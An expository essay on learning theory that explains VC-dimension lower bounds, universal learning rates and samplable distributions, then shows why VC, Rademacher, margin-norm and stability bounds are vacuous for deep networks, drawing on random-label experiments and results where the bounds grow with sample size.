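The usual remedy is to restrict the hypothesis class using prior knowledge, but the VC dimension doesn't help in choosing the restriction (see Sutherland's notes). If we take the class of pass marks and reverse every answer for an arbitrary, fixed set of grades, the new class still has VC dimension 1, but its classifiers look like noise and would be useless to a teacher. A small VC dimension means that the classifiers in a class are similar to each other, but they may all be far from the truth.

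### Putting the difficulty in rare inputs

A class with VC dimension k shatters some set of k inputs. The no-free-lunch argument therefore applies to those inputs, and no method can reliably learn the class from k/2 examples or fewer. But with many more examples, a uniform sample of the set would include nearly all k inputs, and a method could memorise their labels.

Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and colleagues got round this in *A General Lower Bound on the Number of Examples Needed for Learning* by making most of the shattered inputs rare. Their distribution puts probability 1 − 8ε on one input and spreads the rest evenly over the other k − 1. For ε up to 1/8, they proved that any method needs at least (k − 1)/(32ε) examples to reach a true error of ε with 99% confidence, even if some classifier in the class is always right (the realisable case).

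With that many examples, the expected number of draws from the rare inputs is (k − 1)/4. The probability that the sample contains more than half of the rare inputs is at most about 92%. In the remaining samples, at least about 8% of the total, half or more of the rare inputs are missing, and guessing their labels adds at least 2ε to the error on average over the coin tosses. If the method gets the common input right, its error can never exceed 8ε, so an average of at least 2ε requires the error to exceed ε at least one time in seven. The method therefore fails with probability above 1%. This holds even if it has unlimited computing power and may output a classifier from outside the class.

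This lower bound grows with k and 1/ε in the same way as the upper bounds, but its values are much smaller. For a linear classifier with ten inputs (k = 11), an error of 5% and 99% confidence, it gives only 7 examples. An older lower bound from Blumer and colleagues, which depends on the confidence rather than on k, gives 88, and their upper bound gives about 14,000.

Some of the difference was a factor of log(1/ε), which theorists spent decades trying to remove. Hanneke (2015), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning*, removed it by taking a majority vote among classifiers trained on overlapping parts of the sample. The realisable case therefore needs (k + ln(1/δ))/ε examples, up to constant factors. According to *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (2026), methods that must output a member of the class cannot avoid the extra logarithm, but a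 majority vote need not belong to the class.

Noisy labels make the bound on the generalisation gap tight in the same sense. If the source in the birthday-table example draws only ten equally likely students, and a fresh coin toss decides the label in every record, then every table has a true error of 50%. With 10,000 records, however, the table that fits best has a training error of about 48.7%. The gap of 1.3 points is √(k/(2πn)) with k = 10. The Vapnik-Chervonenkis inequality gives 9.5 points for this class, about seven times the actual gap, but its rate is correct, since the gap shrinks only like 1/√n.

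These constructions also complete the proof that a class is PAC learnable if and only if its VC dimension is finite. If the dimension is infinite, the class shatters 2n inputs for every n, so at every sample size, every method fails on some distribution. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David add that, for classification with two labels, learnability is also equivalent to distribution-free uniform convergence. If any method can learn a class for all distributions, then so can the method that picks a classifier with the lowest training error. When a guarantee must hold for every distribution, requiring uniform convergence therefore excludes no learnable class. The equivalence fails in some other learning problems, and, as the next results show, it does not determine what happens on a particular distribution.

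### The worst distribution changes with the sample size

The rare-input construction shows how this happens. Let the rare inputs have total probability q, and consider a method that memorises the labels it has seen and guesses the rest by coin toss. A particular rare input has probability q/(k − 1) and is missing from the sample with probability (1 − q/(k − 1))^n, so the average error is

(q/2)·(1 − q/(k − 1))^n

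For k = 11 this gives:

| Total probability of rare inputs | 100 examples | 1,000 examples | 10,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.8% | 0.0002% | practically 0 |
| 1% | 0.45% | 0.18% | 0.00002% |
| 0.1% | 0.050% | 0.045% | 0.018% |

The error falls exponentially along every row. But the largest error in each column falls only tenfold from one column to the next, from 1.8% to 0.18% to 0.018%, because a different distribution produces it in each column. The lower bound of order k/n describes only these largest errors, whereas a practitioner with one data source has a single distribution, so their error follows one row.

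Bousquet and colleagues worked out which rates are possible in universal learning, where the constants may depend on the distribution. In the realisable case, for any class with at least three classifiers, the best achievable error falls at one of three rates: exponentially, like 1/n, or arbitrarily slowly.

A pass mark can be learned at an exponential rate if grades are whole numbers. One method is to fail everyone until the sample includes a pass, and then set the mark at the lowest passing grade in the sample. It makes no more errors once the sample includes the lowest passing grade that the source ever produces. If that grade has probability p, the chance that it is missing from n examples is (1 − p)^n.

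If grades can be any real number, there may be no such lowest grade. When grades are spread evenly over an interval, the nearest example to the true mark is typically at a distance of order 1/n, so the error also falls like 1/n. For every method, there is a single fixed distribution on which its error falls no faster than 1/n.

The third case is the class of all birthday tables with an unlimited supply of ID numbers, which is not PAC learnable. Still, for any fixed source of ID numbers, the probability that the next one is new tends to zero as the number of examples n grows, and so does the error of a method that memorises. The rate depends on the source. If the i-th ID number has probability proportional to 1/i^1.1, the error falls roughly like n^(−1/11), and halving it takes about 2,000 times as much data. For some sources the error falls even more slowly, and no single rate holds for all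 of them.

A game between a learner and an adversary determines which rate applies. In each round, the adversary names an input, the learner guesses its label, and the adversary declares the guess wrong. The adversary can do this only if some classifier in the class agrees with all the labels so far, including the new one. If the learner can always force the game to end, the best rate is exponential. For example, each classifier might be a pass mark for an exam. If grades are whole numbers, then once a grade of 60 is labelled a pass, only finitely many pass marks remain possible and the game must soon end. If grades are real numbers, the adversary can keep dividing the interval of remaining pass marks forever.

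A version of the game that is harder for the adversary separates the other two rates. In round j the adversary names j inputs, the learner picks a labelling of all of them, and the adversary then declares that labelling true. For pass marks, the learner wins in the second round by picking "the lower grade passes and the higher one fails". If the adversary can keep playing for ever even in this version, the rate is arbitrarily slow.

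The VC dimension is a poor guide to these rates. Suppose there is one school of each size, and a classifier may label any group of students positive as long as they all attend the same school. This class shatters every school, so its VC dimension is infinite, but its rate is exponential because one positive example identifies the school and leaves finitely many possibilities. Conversely, Antos and Lugosi found classes of every finite VC dimension k for which the worst-case rate cannot be improved. For each method, some single distribution keeps the average error at nearly k/(2n) or more for infinitely many sample sizes n. Linear classifiers on real-valued inputs also cannot do better than 1/n in general. The slow worst-case rate therefore does not always depend on changing the distribution as n grows.

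Universal learning also changes which interpolating classifier a method should choose. In PAC learning, all of them are within a logarithmic factor of the best. Bousquet and colleagues give a class with an exponential rate for which some methods that fit the training data perfectly are arbitrarily slow. Each classifier in the class labels at least half of one group of inputs positive and everything else negative. When all the training labels are negative, such a method still has to choose a classifier that labels at least half of some group positive, and a bad rule for choosing the group can make the error fall arbitrarily slowly. A better method labels every input negative until the training data include a positive example.

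The constants in these rates depend on the unknown data distribution, so a teacher with 10,000 records cannot tell from an exponential rate whether the error is already tiny or has yet to start falling quickly. The PAC bound is pessimistic, but it gives a numerical limit on the error for that many records. *A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning* (2026) extends the theory to data on which no classifier in the class is perfect, where it has to allow for rates that come arbitrarily close to a given rate.

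### Distributions that a computer can generate

Some hard distributions may be so complicated that nothing in the real world could produce them. *Samplability makes learning easier* (Blanc, Koch and colleagues, 2025) therefore requires a learner to succeed only on samplable distributions, which are those that a circuit of reasonable size can generate from random bits.

They construct a class for which this makes an enormous difference. Let the inputs be strings of 100 bits, and choose a random set H of about 2^50 of them. The class contains every way of labelling the strings in H, with all other strings labelled 0. It shatters H, so its VC dimension is about 10^15, and distribution-free learning requires on the order of that many examples. A small circuit, however, can produce strings from H only by storing them, and it has room for few. Its other outputs are almost never in H. A learner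 that memorises the labels in its sample and answers 0 elsewhere therefore does well with a number of examples roughly proportional to the circuit's size.

The proof uses another union bound, this time over distributions. Once a distribution's most common strings are set aside, it is extremely unlikely to put much probability on a random H, and there are few enough small circuits that these probabilities still add up to a small total. For other classes, Blanc and colleagues show that weakening the assumption about the source by allowing a slightly larger circuit raises the number of examples needed from polynomial to exponential.

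They conclude that VC lower bounds can be overly pessimistic, but they describe samplability as a baseline requirement for real data, not a full description of it. The requirement is too weak to remove the lower bound for ordinary classes. For example, linear classifiers shatter the origin and one point on each axis, and a few lines of code can sample from those points with any probabilities. The hard distribution of Ehrenfeucht and colleagues is therefore samplable, and the lower bound still holds.

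### Adapting to the inputs

A learner might also do better by using what its sample reveals about the distribution of inputs. Smart learning aims to do about as well on every input distribution as a method designed for that distribution. Earlier work had shown that this is impossible for some classes. On these classes, methods that know the input distribution quickly reach a low error, while any method without that knowledge does little better than guessing on some distribution.

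Dughmi and Pour (2026), in *Relatively Smart*, trace the failure to input distributions that look the same in a sample but call for different methods. In one of their examples, every classifier in the class gives the same label to all but about √N of the N inputs. With N = 10,000 equally likely inputs, a method that always predicts the more frequent training label has an error of about 2% after a single example. But if the 100 or so exceptions come up often, the same method may do badly. Checking from unlabelled inputs that the source is close to uniform takes on the order of √N = 100 draws, so the low error can't be certified until long after the first example.

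Their weaker goal is to compete only with error rates that can be certified from unlabelled inputs. The one-inclusion graph learner, which minimises the worst-case error in predicting each label in a data set from the rest, achieves this but needs many more examples. If a specialised method has a certifiable error of r from m examples, this learner has an error of at most about 2.7r + η from 2.7m²/η examples, for any margin η. When m is 100 and η is 5 percentage points, the guarantee requires about 540,000 examples. Dughmi and Pour also prove that no method can avoid a nearly quadratic increase in the number of examples for all classes.

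As they note, the classical lower bound would hold even if the learner knew exactly how likely each input is. In the constructions above, the learner would still have to guess the missing labels. It can do better than the worst case only if the labels of different inputs are related in some way.

### A set of problems and a single problem

Kawaguchi, Kaelbling and Bengio (2017), in *Generalization in Deep Learning*, argue that much of the apparent conflict between theory and practice comes from comparing statements about different things. Learning theory usually concerns every allowed distribution and every data set drawn from it, whereas the puzzle about deep learning concerns one distribution and one data set, such as a standard collection of photographs and the sample used to train a network.

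An upper bound guarantees a small gap between training error and true error if the class of classifiers is simple, but it does not determine the gap for a complex class. A lower bound or no-free-lunch theorem proves that learning fails on some distribution, which may not be the distribution of photographs. A network from a huge class can therefore do well on photographs without contradicting either kind of result. Its training error and true error depend only on the network itself, the training set and the distribution, not on which other classifiers the method could have output.

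Kawaguchi and colleagues illustrate this with a linear model that has more weights than training examples, so it can fit any training labels. Suppose some weights predict both the training and the test data perfectly, and some direction in weight space affects no prediction on either. Moving the weights in that direction can make them as large and as far from the original ones as one likes, while the training and test errors stay at zero. So neither a small class nor small weights are necessary for good performance on a given data set, although either may be sufficient.

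This removes the contradiction but does not explain why deep networks generalise. To show that a rich class is compatible with a small gap, Kawaguchi and colleagues use a method that outputs a good classifier built into it in advance, which real training does not have. A result about a single data set also gives no reason to expect the same result on the next one. An explanation needs to cover a set of problems larger than one distribution but smaller than all distributions. For the first open problem that Kawaguchi and colleagues pose, that set would have to separate images with their natural labels from images with random labels, even though the same networks can fit both.

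## What do the bounds say about a real neural network?

*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) showed that standard networks can fit random labels as well as natural ones. This result badly damaged the reputation of capacity bounds, which depend on how flexibly a class of classifiers can fit labels, as measured by the number of classifiers, the VC dimension or the Rademacher complexity. But these bounds were already vacuous for networks of that size, and a short calculation shows by how much.

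### A million parameters and 50,000 images

Take a network with one million parameters, each stored as a 32-bit number, and the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. The parameters fill 32 million bits, so the class contains at most 2^32,000,000 classifiers and ln|H| is at most 22.2 million. With 95% confidence, the finite-class bound limits the generalisation gap to

√( (22,200,000 + 3.7) / 100,000 ) ≈ 15

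It would take 11 million images to bring the bound down to 1, the largest possible gap, and about 1.1 billion to bring it down to 0.1. The sharper formula for interpolating classifiers still requires 222 million images to guarantee an error of at most 10%.

Even with only one bit per parameter, the bound is still 2.6. Removing duplicates, such as networks that differ only in the order of their hidden units, doesn't help much either. A layer of 512 units has 512! orderings, but dividing |H| by that number lowers ln|H| by only about 2,700. With 50,000 images, the bound guarantees a gap of at most 0.1 only for networks with no more than about 45 parameters of 32 bits each.

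### The VC dimension of a network

If the weights can be any real numbers, the class is infinite and we need its VC dimension. This depends on the non-linear function that each unit applies to its input. The usual choice is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with zero. For piecewise-linear functions like this one, Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017), in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, proved that the largest VC dimension of a network with W weights and L layers lies between

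c·WL·log(W/L) and C·WL·log W

for some constants c and C. For networks of practical shapes, the two expressions differ only by a constant factor. If the units output only 0 or 1, the VC dimension is of order W·log W, whatever the depth.

Bartlett and colleagues prove the upper limit by fixing n inputs and varying the weights. On each input, each unit is either on or off. As long as no unit switches, the output on each input is a polynomial in the weights, and Warren's lemma limits how many sign patterns a set of polynomials can produce. They count the regions of weight space in which no unit switches, layer by layer, and then the labellings within each region. The total grows like a power of n, with an exponent of at most about WL. Shattering n inputs requires 2^n labellings, which exceeds this total once n is well above WL·log W.

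The lower limit comes from a network that stores a lookup table in its weights. Each input specifies a row and a column of the table. The first layer selects the weight for that row, whose binary digits are the row's labels, and later layers strip off the digits a few at a time until they reach the right column. With 1,000 rows of 20 digits, 1,000 weights hold 20,000 arbitrary labels, although the network needs further weights to extract them. A deeper network can extract more digits from each weight, which is why the VC dimension grows with depth.

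The class contains networks that store labels in the digits of their weights, so better counting cannot make its VC dimension small. The bound is loose because it must hold for every classifier in the class, including these networks, which gradient descent has no obvious reason to find.

Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, computed an upper limit of this kind on the VC dimension of six networks that they had trained on 55,000 MNIST digits to tell 0–4 from 5–9. The networks had between 326,000 and 2.4 million parameters, and their test errors were 1.3% to 1.8%. The limits ranged from 26 million to 187 million. The true VC dimensions could be lower, so these limits alone don't prove that the guarantee is vacuous. However, Dziugaite and Roy note that the VC dimension is typically at least the number of parameters, so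 a first layer of 72 hidden units is enough to make the guarantee vacuous on MNIST.

*Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers* (Yang, Srebro and Li, 2026) extends the analysis to transformers, the networks behind current language models. For input sequences of T tokens (words or parts of words), the VC dimension is at most of order LW·log(TW), with a nearly matching lower limit. With a billion weights (W), 50 layers (L) and 1,000 tokens (T), LW·log₂(TW) is about 2 trillion. Leaving constants aside, a distribution-free guarantee would need trillions of independent sequences. Lengthening the sequences to a million tokens raises this figure by only a quarter. The theorem assumes hard attention, in which each position takes information only from the positions that score highest for it. Real transformers use a smooth version called softmax, which can simulate the logistic function, and the limits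 on VC dimension for networks with logistic units are considerably worse.

A vacuous upper bound is compatible with a very small generalisation gap. *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, a 2026 retrospective on the 2016 experiment, therefore overstates what such bounds imply when it claims that, if the VC results are roughly tight, no network with even 100,000 parameters should do anything useful on new data.

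### Training on random labels

In 2016, a defender of capacity bounds could still reply that training reaches only a small part of the class. Stochastic gradient descent starts from small random weights and runs for a limited time, so the set of classifiers it can reach might be simple enough for a useful bound. Zhang and colleagues call the size of this set the effective capacity.

Zhang and colleagues tested this idea by training the same networks on altered copies of the data. Most of their runs used CIFAR-10, where each network had 24 to 35 times as many parameters as training images. They compared six conditions:

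- true labels;
- partially corrupted labels, where each label had a fixed probability of being replaced by a random one;
- random labels for every image;
- shuffled pixels, with the same rearrangement for all training and test images;
- random pixels, with a different rearrangement for each image;
- Gaussian noise in place of the images, with matching mean and variance.

Shuffling the pixels of every image in the same way leaves the label predictable in principle, but destroys the local patterns that convolutional networks are designed to detect by applying the same small filters across an image. In the random-label and noise conditions, there is no relationship between images and labels to learn.

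The networks fitted the training data in every condition with the same training settings. The table shows results for true and random labels with weight decay and data augmentation switched off. Inception and AlexNet are reduced versions of those convolutional networks, and the last two networks are fully connected. All five had zero training error on the true labels.

| Network | Parameters | Test error, true labels | Training error, random labels | Test error, random labels |
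|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 14.3% | 0% | 90.2% |
| Small Inception without batch normalisation | 1,649,402 | 18.0% | 0% | 89.9% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 23.9% | 0.2% | 90.1% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 units | 1,735,178 | 47.6% | 0% | 89.5% |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | 1,209,866 | 49.5% | 0.7% | 89.4% |

As Zhang and colleagues corrupted more of the labels, the training error stayed at zero while the test error rose steadily towards 90%, the error expected from guessing among ten categories. The networks evidently learned whatever regularity remained in the labels and memorised the rest.

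The larger test used ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 categories, and a full-size Inception V3 network. With random labels, the network fitted 95.2% of the training set, although Zhang and colleagues had not tuned the training for this task. Its accuracy on test images was 0.11%, about the same as guessing. With true labels and no regularisation, its test accuracy was 59.8%.

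Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro had earlier found on MNIST and CIFAR-10 that test error kept falling as they enlarged networks beyond the size needed for zero training error. They also ran experiments with partly random data.

### The cost of memorising

Random labels took longer to fit, but only by what Zhang and colleagues call a small constant factor. *The paper that killed deep learning theory* estimates this factor from their graph at 1.5 to 3.5. The networks made little progress at first and then converged quickly. They started making progress sooner on random pixels and Gaussian noise than on natural images with random labels, perhaps because noise images differ more from each other than photographs of the same kind of object do.

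*Memorization in image classification* (Attri and Guth, 2026) counted how many passes through the training set a convolutional network needed to fit 95% of its labels. For n images from CIFAR-10, the number of passes closely followed a + b/n, where b was about 75,000 in all conditions. The constant a was 10.3 for true labels, 34.7 for random labels and 29.4 for random pixels. With all 50,000 images, the formula gives about 12 passes for true labels and 36 for random ones. With 3,125 images, it gives 34 and 59. Random labels therefore take about three times as many passes as true labels on the full data set, but less than twice as many on the smaller one. Random labels also need fewer passes when there are more of them, which is odd because one image's label gives the network no information about another's. Attri and Guth do not identify the mechanism.

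Memorising twice as many randomly labelled images also took networks about a third wider. Random pixels were harder to memorise, and when Attri and Guth raised the batch size and learning rate along with the amount of data, some runs had not finished memorising after 100 passes. Networks that had memorised the same random labels from different starting weights made different predictions on unseen images, whereas networks trained on true labels largely agreed.

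### With and without regularisation

A regulariser is an addition to training meant to favour simpler classifiers. Weight decay keeps the weights small, dropout switches off random units during training, and data augmentation supplies altered copies of the images. In classical theory, regularisers could explain why a network generalises even when its class of possible classifiers is large, because they might confine training to a small part of that class.

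Zhang and colleagues' networks did somewhat worse without regularisers, but still far better than guessing. On CIFAR-10, the small Inception's test error was 11.0% with weight decay and random cropping, and 14.3% with neither. The architecture mattered much more, since the fully connected networks mislabelled about half of the test images with or without weight decay. On ImageNet, removing all regularisers raised the test error from 22.2% to 40.2%, but with data augmentation alone it was 27.1%.

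Regularisers also mostly did not prevent memorisation. With weight decay, the small Inception and the three-layer network still fitted the random labels perfectly, though AlexNet failed to converge. After longer training, Inception fitted more than 99% of random labels even with data augmentation. On ImageNet, Inception V3 fitted 91% of random labels with both dropout and weight decay. Zhang and colleagues concluded that explicit regularisation is neither necessary nor by itself sufficient to control the generalisation gap, and the evidence supports this for most of their networks.

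### A small network that fits any labels

Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer ReLU network with 2n + d weights can produce any outputs on any n distinct inputs with d coordinates. For their CIFAR-10 images, which they cropped to 28 by 28 pixels in three colours, that is about 102,000 weights, less than a tenth of the number of parameters in the smallest network in the table.

1. Choose a direction a such that the projections of the n inputs onto it are all different, and sort them as x₁ < x₂ < … < xₙ. The direction uses d weights, which all the hidden units share.
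2. Give each hidden unit a threshold, placed so that b₁ < x₁ < b₂ < x₂ < … < bₙ < xₙ. Unit j outputs max(x − bⱼ, 0), so it is active only from the j-th input onwards.
3. Set the output weights one at a time. Only the first unit is active on the first input, so w₁ alone determines the output there. On the second input, w₂ corrects whatever the first unit produces, and so on.

Suppose the projections are 1, 2 and 3, the thresholds are 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, and the desired outputs are +1, −1 and +1. The first input requires 0.5w₁ = 1, so w₁ = 2. The second requires 3 + 0.5w₂ = −1, so w₂ = −8. The third requires 5 − 12 + 0.5w₃ = 1, so w₃ = 16.

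The experimental result doesn't follow from the theorem, because the theorem's construction uses one hidden unit per training example, whereas the fully connected networks in the experiment had only 512 units per layer. The construction also sets the weights directly and doesn't show that gradient descent would find them.

### From random labels to Rademacher complexity

The Rademacher complexity R(H) is the agreement between a sequence of coin tosses and the classifier in H that best matches it, averaged over sequences. If classifiers in H can fit random labels, R(H) is therefore at its maximum.

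1. If some classifier in H matches every toss σᵢ on the n training inputs, then each product σᵢ·h(xᵢ) equals 1 and so does their average. No agreement can be higher.
2. If this happens for every sequence of tosses, R(H) is an average of ones, so R(H) = 1.
3. The Rademacher bound on the true error adds R(H) and a small margin to the training error, so it is then above 1 for every classifier in H. This includes the network trained on the true labels, because R(H) does not depend on them.

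With 50,000 images there are 2^50,000 possible label sequences, too many to try, but one random sequence is enough to estimate R(H) to within 0.012 with 95% confidence. Dziugaite and Roy trained a network with one hidden layer of 600 units on MNIST images with random binary labels. After 120 passes through the data, compared with the 20 they used for true labels, the training error was 0.7%. The agreement between the network's predictions and the random labels was therefore 1 − 2 × 0.007 = 0.986, which puts R(H) at 0.97 or more.

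If training had failed to fit the random labels, R(H) could still have been 1, because the class might contain a better classifier that training missed. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes training on random labels as an empirical approximation to Rademacher complexity, but strictly speaking this training gives a lower estimate.

The original experiment had ten labels, and in 2016 Zhang and colleagues only remarked that the same would hold for related two-label problems. *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2021) instead applies the complexity to a classifier's errors, so the test is whether some classifier is wrong on exactly the images whose coins land heads. This means fitting a training set in which about half of the labels are wrong, and the networks had fitted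 partially corrupted labels at every level of corruption.

### What the experiment rules out

In *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) set out the argument against a small effective capacity. If the classifiers that training can reach formed a simple class, their training and true errors would be close for any labels. With random labels the true error is 90%, so the training error would also be near 90%, but it was zero. The reachable class is therefore not simple, even though the same procedure generalises well on natural labels.

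The argument doesn't need a notion of capacity. The small Inception had a gap of 14 points with true labels and 90 points with random ones, using the same architecture, images, sample size and training settings. Any bound that depends only on these shared factors has the same value in both cases. It must be at least about 90 points to be valid for random labels, so it cannot explain the 14-point gap. Bounds based on uniform stability cannot explain it either, because uniform stability limits how much replacing one training example can change the result, and that limit has to hold for all labels.

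A bound of 100% is nearly right for random labels, where the actual generalisation gap is 90 points. It is far too high for photographs with their true labels, because the same number has to cover both kinds of data.

The argument does not apply to a bound that can take different values in the two cases. Such a bound might depend on the trained network, whose weights vary with the labels it has fitted. Sterkenburg and colleagues cite a remark by Belkin that the experiment does not rule out margin bounds, which depend on how decisively a network classifies its training examples. A bound might also cover only the classifiers that training produces when labels come from the true distribution. The experiment shows that the class of classifiers that training can reach is large when the labels can be anything, but it does not show how large that class is for labels from the true distribution alone.

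Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, read the experiment in this limited way. They take it to show that uniform convergence fails on the whole hypothesis class and should be applied in a way that depends on the algorithm. Using different evidence, they argue that even the algorithm-dependent approach can fail, which they call "a much different claim".

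Zhang and colleagues also became more cautious. In 2016 they wrote that their observations rule out VC dimension, Rademacher complexity and uniform stability as explanations of why the networks generalise. In the 2021 version they say only that the observations rule out "several standard generalization bounds". They present the experiment as a test for any proposed measure of generalisation. A measure fails the test if it comes out the same on natural and randomised data. A new section surveys the tighter bounds and other work that followed the original paper, and concludes that a full mathematical account is still a challenge.

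## Do bounds tailored to the trained network do better?

The random-label experiment did not rule out bounds that depend on the weights training finds, such as margin and norm bounds, or on how the training algorithm responds to its data, such as stability bounds. Some of these bounds give different values for true and random labels. But they are still usually vacuous for networks of ordinary size, and in one set of experiments they grew as the amount of training data increased.

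### Margins and norms

A network that sorts images into ten categories gives each category a score and predicts the one with the highest score. Its margin on an example is the score of the correct category minus the highest of the other scores, so a positive margin means a correct prediction. If the margins are large, small changes to the weights do not change any prediction on the training set. One can then prove a bound by grouping similar networks and counting the groups, much as Bottou grouped similar patterns of errors. However, a margin bound counts a training example as an error unless its margin exceeds some threshold γ.

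The size of a margin means nothing on its own, because doubling the last layer's weights doubles every margin without changing any prediction. So a margin bound is valid only if it divides the margin by some measure of the network's scale, as Nagarajan explains in *Explaining generalization in deep learning*. The usual measure is the product of the layers' spectral norms. A matrix's spectral norm is the largest factor by which it can lengthen a vector. ReLUs never move two vectors further apart, so if a network's spectral norms multiply to 32, the difference between two outputs is at most 32 times the difference between their inputs. *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds* (2026) describes this product as the network's global Lipschitz constant, meaning its greatest sensitivity to changes in the input. Strictly, the product is an upper limit on that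 constant, which the network reaches only if each layer's output points in the direction that the next layer stretches most.

Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, proved that with probability at least 1 − δ, every network and every threshold γ satisfy

true error ≤ (share of training examples with margin ≤ γ) + Õ( B·R/(γ√n) + √(ln(1/δ)/n) )

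where B is the typical length of an input and Õ hides constants and logarithms. The spectral complexity R of a network with L layers is

R = (s₁·s₂·…·s_L) · ( Σ (bᵢ/sᵢ)^(2/3) )^(3/2)

Here sᵢ is the spectral norm of layer i, and bᵢ measures how far the layer's weights are from a reference matrix (possibly zero) fixed in advance. For each unit, the difference between its incoming weights and the reference weights is a vector, and bᵢ is the sum of these vectors' lengths over all units in the layer.

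If we double all the weights in a five-layer network with reference zero, the product of spectral norms and the margins both grow 32-fold. The ratios bᵢ/sᵢ stay the same, so the bound doesn't change. The number of parameters appears only inside logarithms. The guarantee still covers every distribution and every network at once, but the limit now depends on the network's weights.

The proof has three steps.

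1. For each layer, choose a finite list of matrices such that every allowed weight matrix gives nearly the same output on the training data as some matrix in the list.
2. Replace the layers one by one with matrices from the lists. Later layers magnify the error from each replacement by at most the product of their spectral norms. The number of representative networks is the product of the lengths of the lists, so its logarithm is a sum over layers.
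3. Convert this count into a limit on Rademacher complexity with Dudley's argument.

Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro (2017), in *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks*, reached a similar bound by adding random noise to the weights. If the noise matrix Uᵢ in each of d layers has a spectral norm of at most sᵢ/d, the output changes by at most

e·B·(s₁·…·s_d)·Σ ‖Uᵢ‖/sᵢ

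where B now limits the length of every input. A network with large margins and small norms therefore tolerates a lot of noise, so its exact weights matter little, and a PAC-Bayes argument turns this tolerance into a bound. For width h, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the bound on the gap is

√( B²·d²·h·(s₁·…·s_d)²·Σ(fᵢ/sᵢ)² / (γ²n) )

where fᵢ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights in layer i.

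Neyshabur and colleagues compared their bound with the VC bound in the most favourable case, where B²·(s₁·…·s_d)²/γ² is about 1. Even then, their bound is smaller only if (fᵢ/sᵢ)² is well below h/d. For five layers of width 1,024, h/d is about 205, and (fᵢ/sᵢ)² can range from 1, for a layer that responds to only one direction in its input, to 1,024. Even if it were 1 for all five layers, the expression would be about 1.46 with the 60,000 training images of MNIST, so the bound would be vacuous. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the bound of Bartlett and colleagues is never worse, but it is about the same when the weights are spread evenly over the units.

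The bound does distinguish true labels from random ones. Bartlett and colleagues trained AlexNet on CIFAR-10 without regularisation, once with true labels and once with random ones. The raw margins looked similar, but after division by the spectral complexity, the margins for random labels were clearly smaller. The product of spectral norms kept growing after the generalisation gap had levelled off, and dividing by the margins removed this growth. Judged by normalised margins, MNIST also looked much easier than CIFAR-10, but CIFAR-100 with its true labels looked about as hard as CIFAR-10 with random ones.

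### Stability

A stability bound doesn't describe a class of classifiers at all. It depends on how much the result of training changes when we replace one training example. Let A(S) be the classifier that algorithm A produces from S, and let S⁽ⁱ⁾ be S with its i-th example replaced. The algorithm is uniformly stable with constant β if, for all training sets, replacements and test examples z,

| loss of A(S) on z − loss of A(S⁽ⁱ⁾) on z | ≤ β

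The average generalisation gap is then at most β, for a reason that takes three steps.

1. The i-th example zᵢ had no influence on A(S⁽ⁱ⁾), so the average loss of A(S⁽ⁱ⁾) on zᵢ equals the average true loss.
2. The average loss of A(S) on zᵢ, taken over all i, is the average training loss.
3. By stability, the two losses differ by at most β for each i.

A rule that ignores its data has β = 0. A lookup table has β = 1, the largest possible value, because its prediction for a student can go from right to wrong when that student's record is removed from the training set.

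Bousquet and Elisseeff introduced uniform stability in 2002, and Hardt and colleagues applied it to stochastic gradient descent in 2016. If the loss is smooth and convex (bowl-shaped) in the weights and changes at a rate of at most G, and the steps are small enough, then β is at most (2G²/n) times the sum of the step sizes. With G = 1 and steps of size 0.01 on one example at a time, each pass through the data adds 0.02 to this limit, whatever n is. After 50 passes the limit reaches 1, which is vacuous for a loss between 0 and 1. More data lowers the limit only if the steps get smaller or training makes fewer passes.

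The loss of a deep network is not convex. According to *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker, 2026), formulas for the stability constant give vacuous bounds even for small networks, because they allow for arbitrary replacements of training examples and do not account for the actual algorithm and data. Numerical estimates can be much smaller, but they are not guarantees. Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker instead use software verification to enclose all the weights that training could reach if some examples in the observed data set were different. A concentration inequality then extends the result to other samples from the same distribution. Their bounds on the average gap are orders of magnitude tighter than those of other methods that give guarantees. The largest application was to classification heads, the final layers that researchers add to a language model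 and train for a particular task.

### More data, larger bounds

A useful bound should fall as the training set grows, at about the same rate as the error. Nagarajan and Kolter tested whether the two spectral-norm bounds do this, measuring distances from the random starting weights. They trained fully connected networks with five layers of width 1,024 on MNIST training sets of different sizes, using stochastic gradient descent with a batch size of 1. To make the networks comparable across sample sizes, they stopped training once a network classified 99% of its training images with a margin of at least 10.

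The test error fell like n^(−0.43), but the bounds grew at least as fast as n^0.68. With 16 times as much data, the error therefore fell to less than a third of its value and the bounds grew more than sixfold. The bounds grew because the weights' distance from their starting point grew at least like n^0.4 and the product of their spectral norms grew roughly in proportion to n. The VC bound is large, but it shrinks like 1/√n.

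Nagarajan and Kolter tried several ways to repair the bounds. They measured distances from the centre of the region that training reaches, instead of from the starting point. But two networks trained from the same start on different samples also ended up further apart as n grew. All the networks on the straight line between them had about the same test error, so the distance made little difference to performance. They also tried setting γ to the median margin. Half of the training examples then count as mistakes, which leaves half of the error unexplained, and the bounds still grew like n^0.48.

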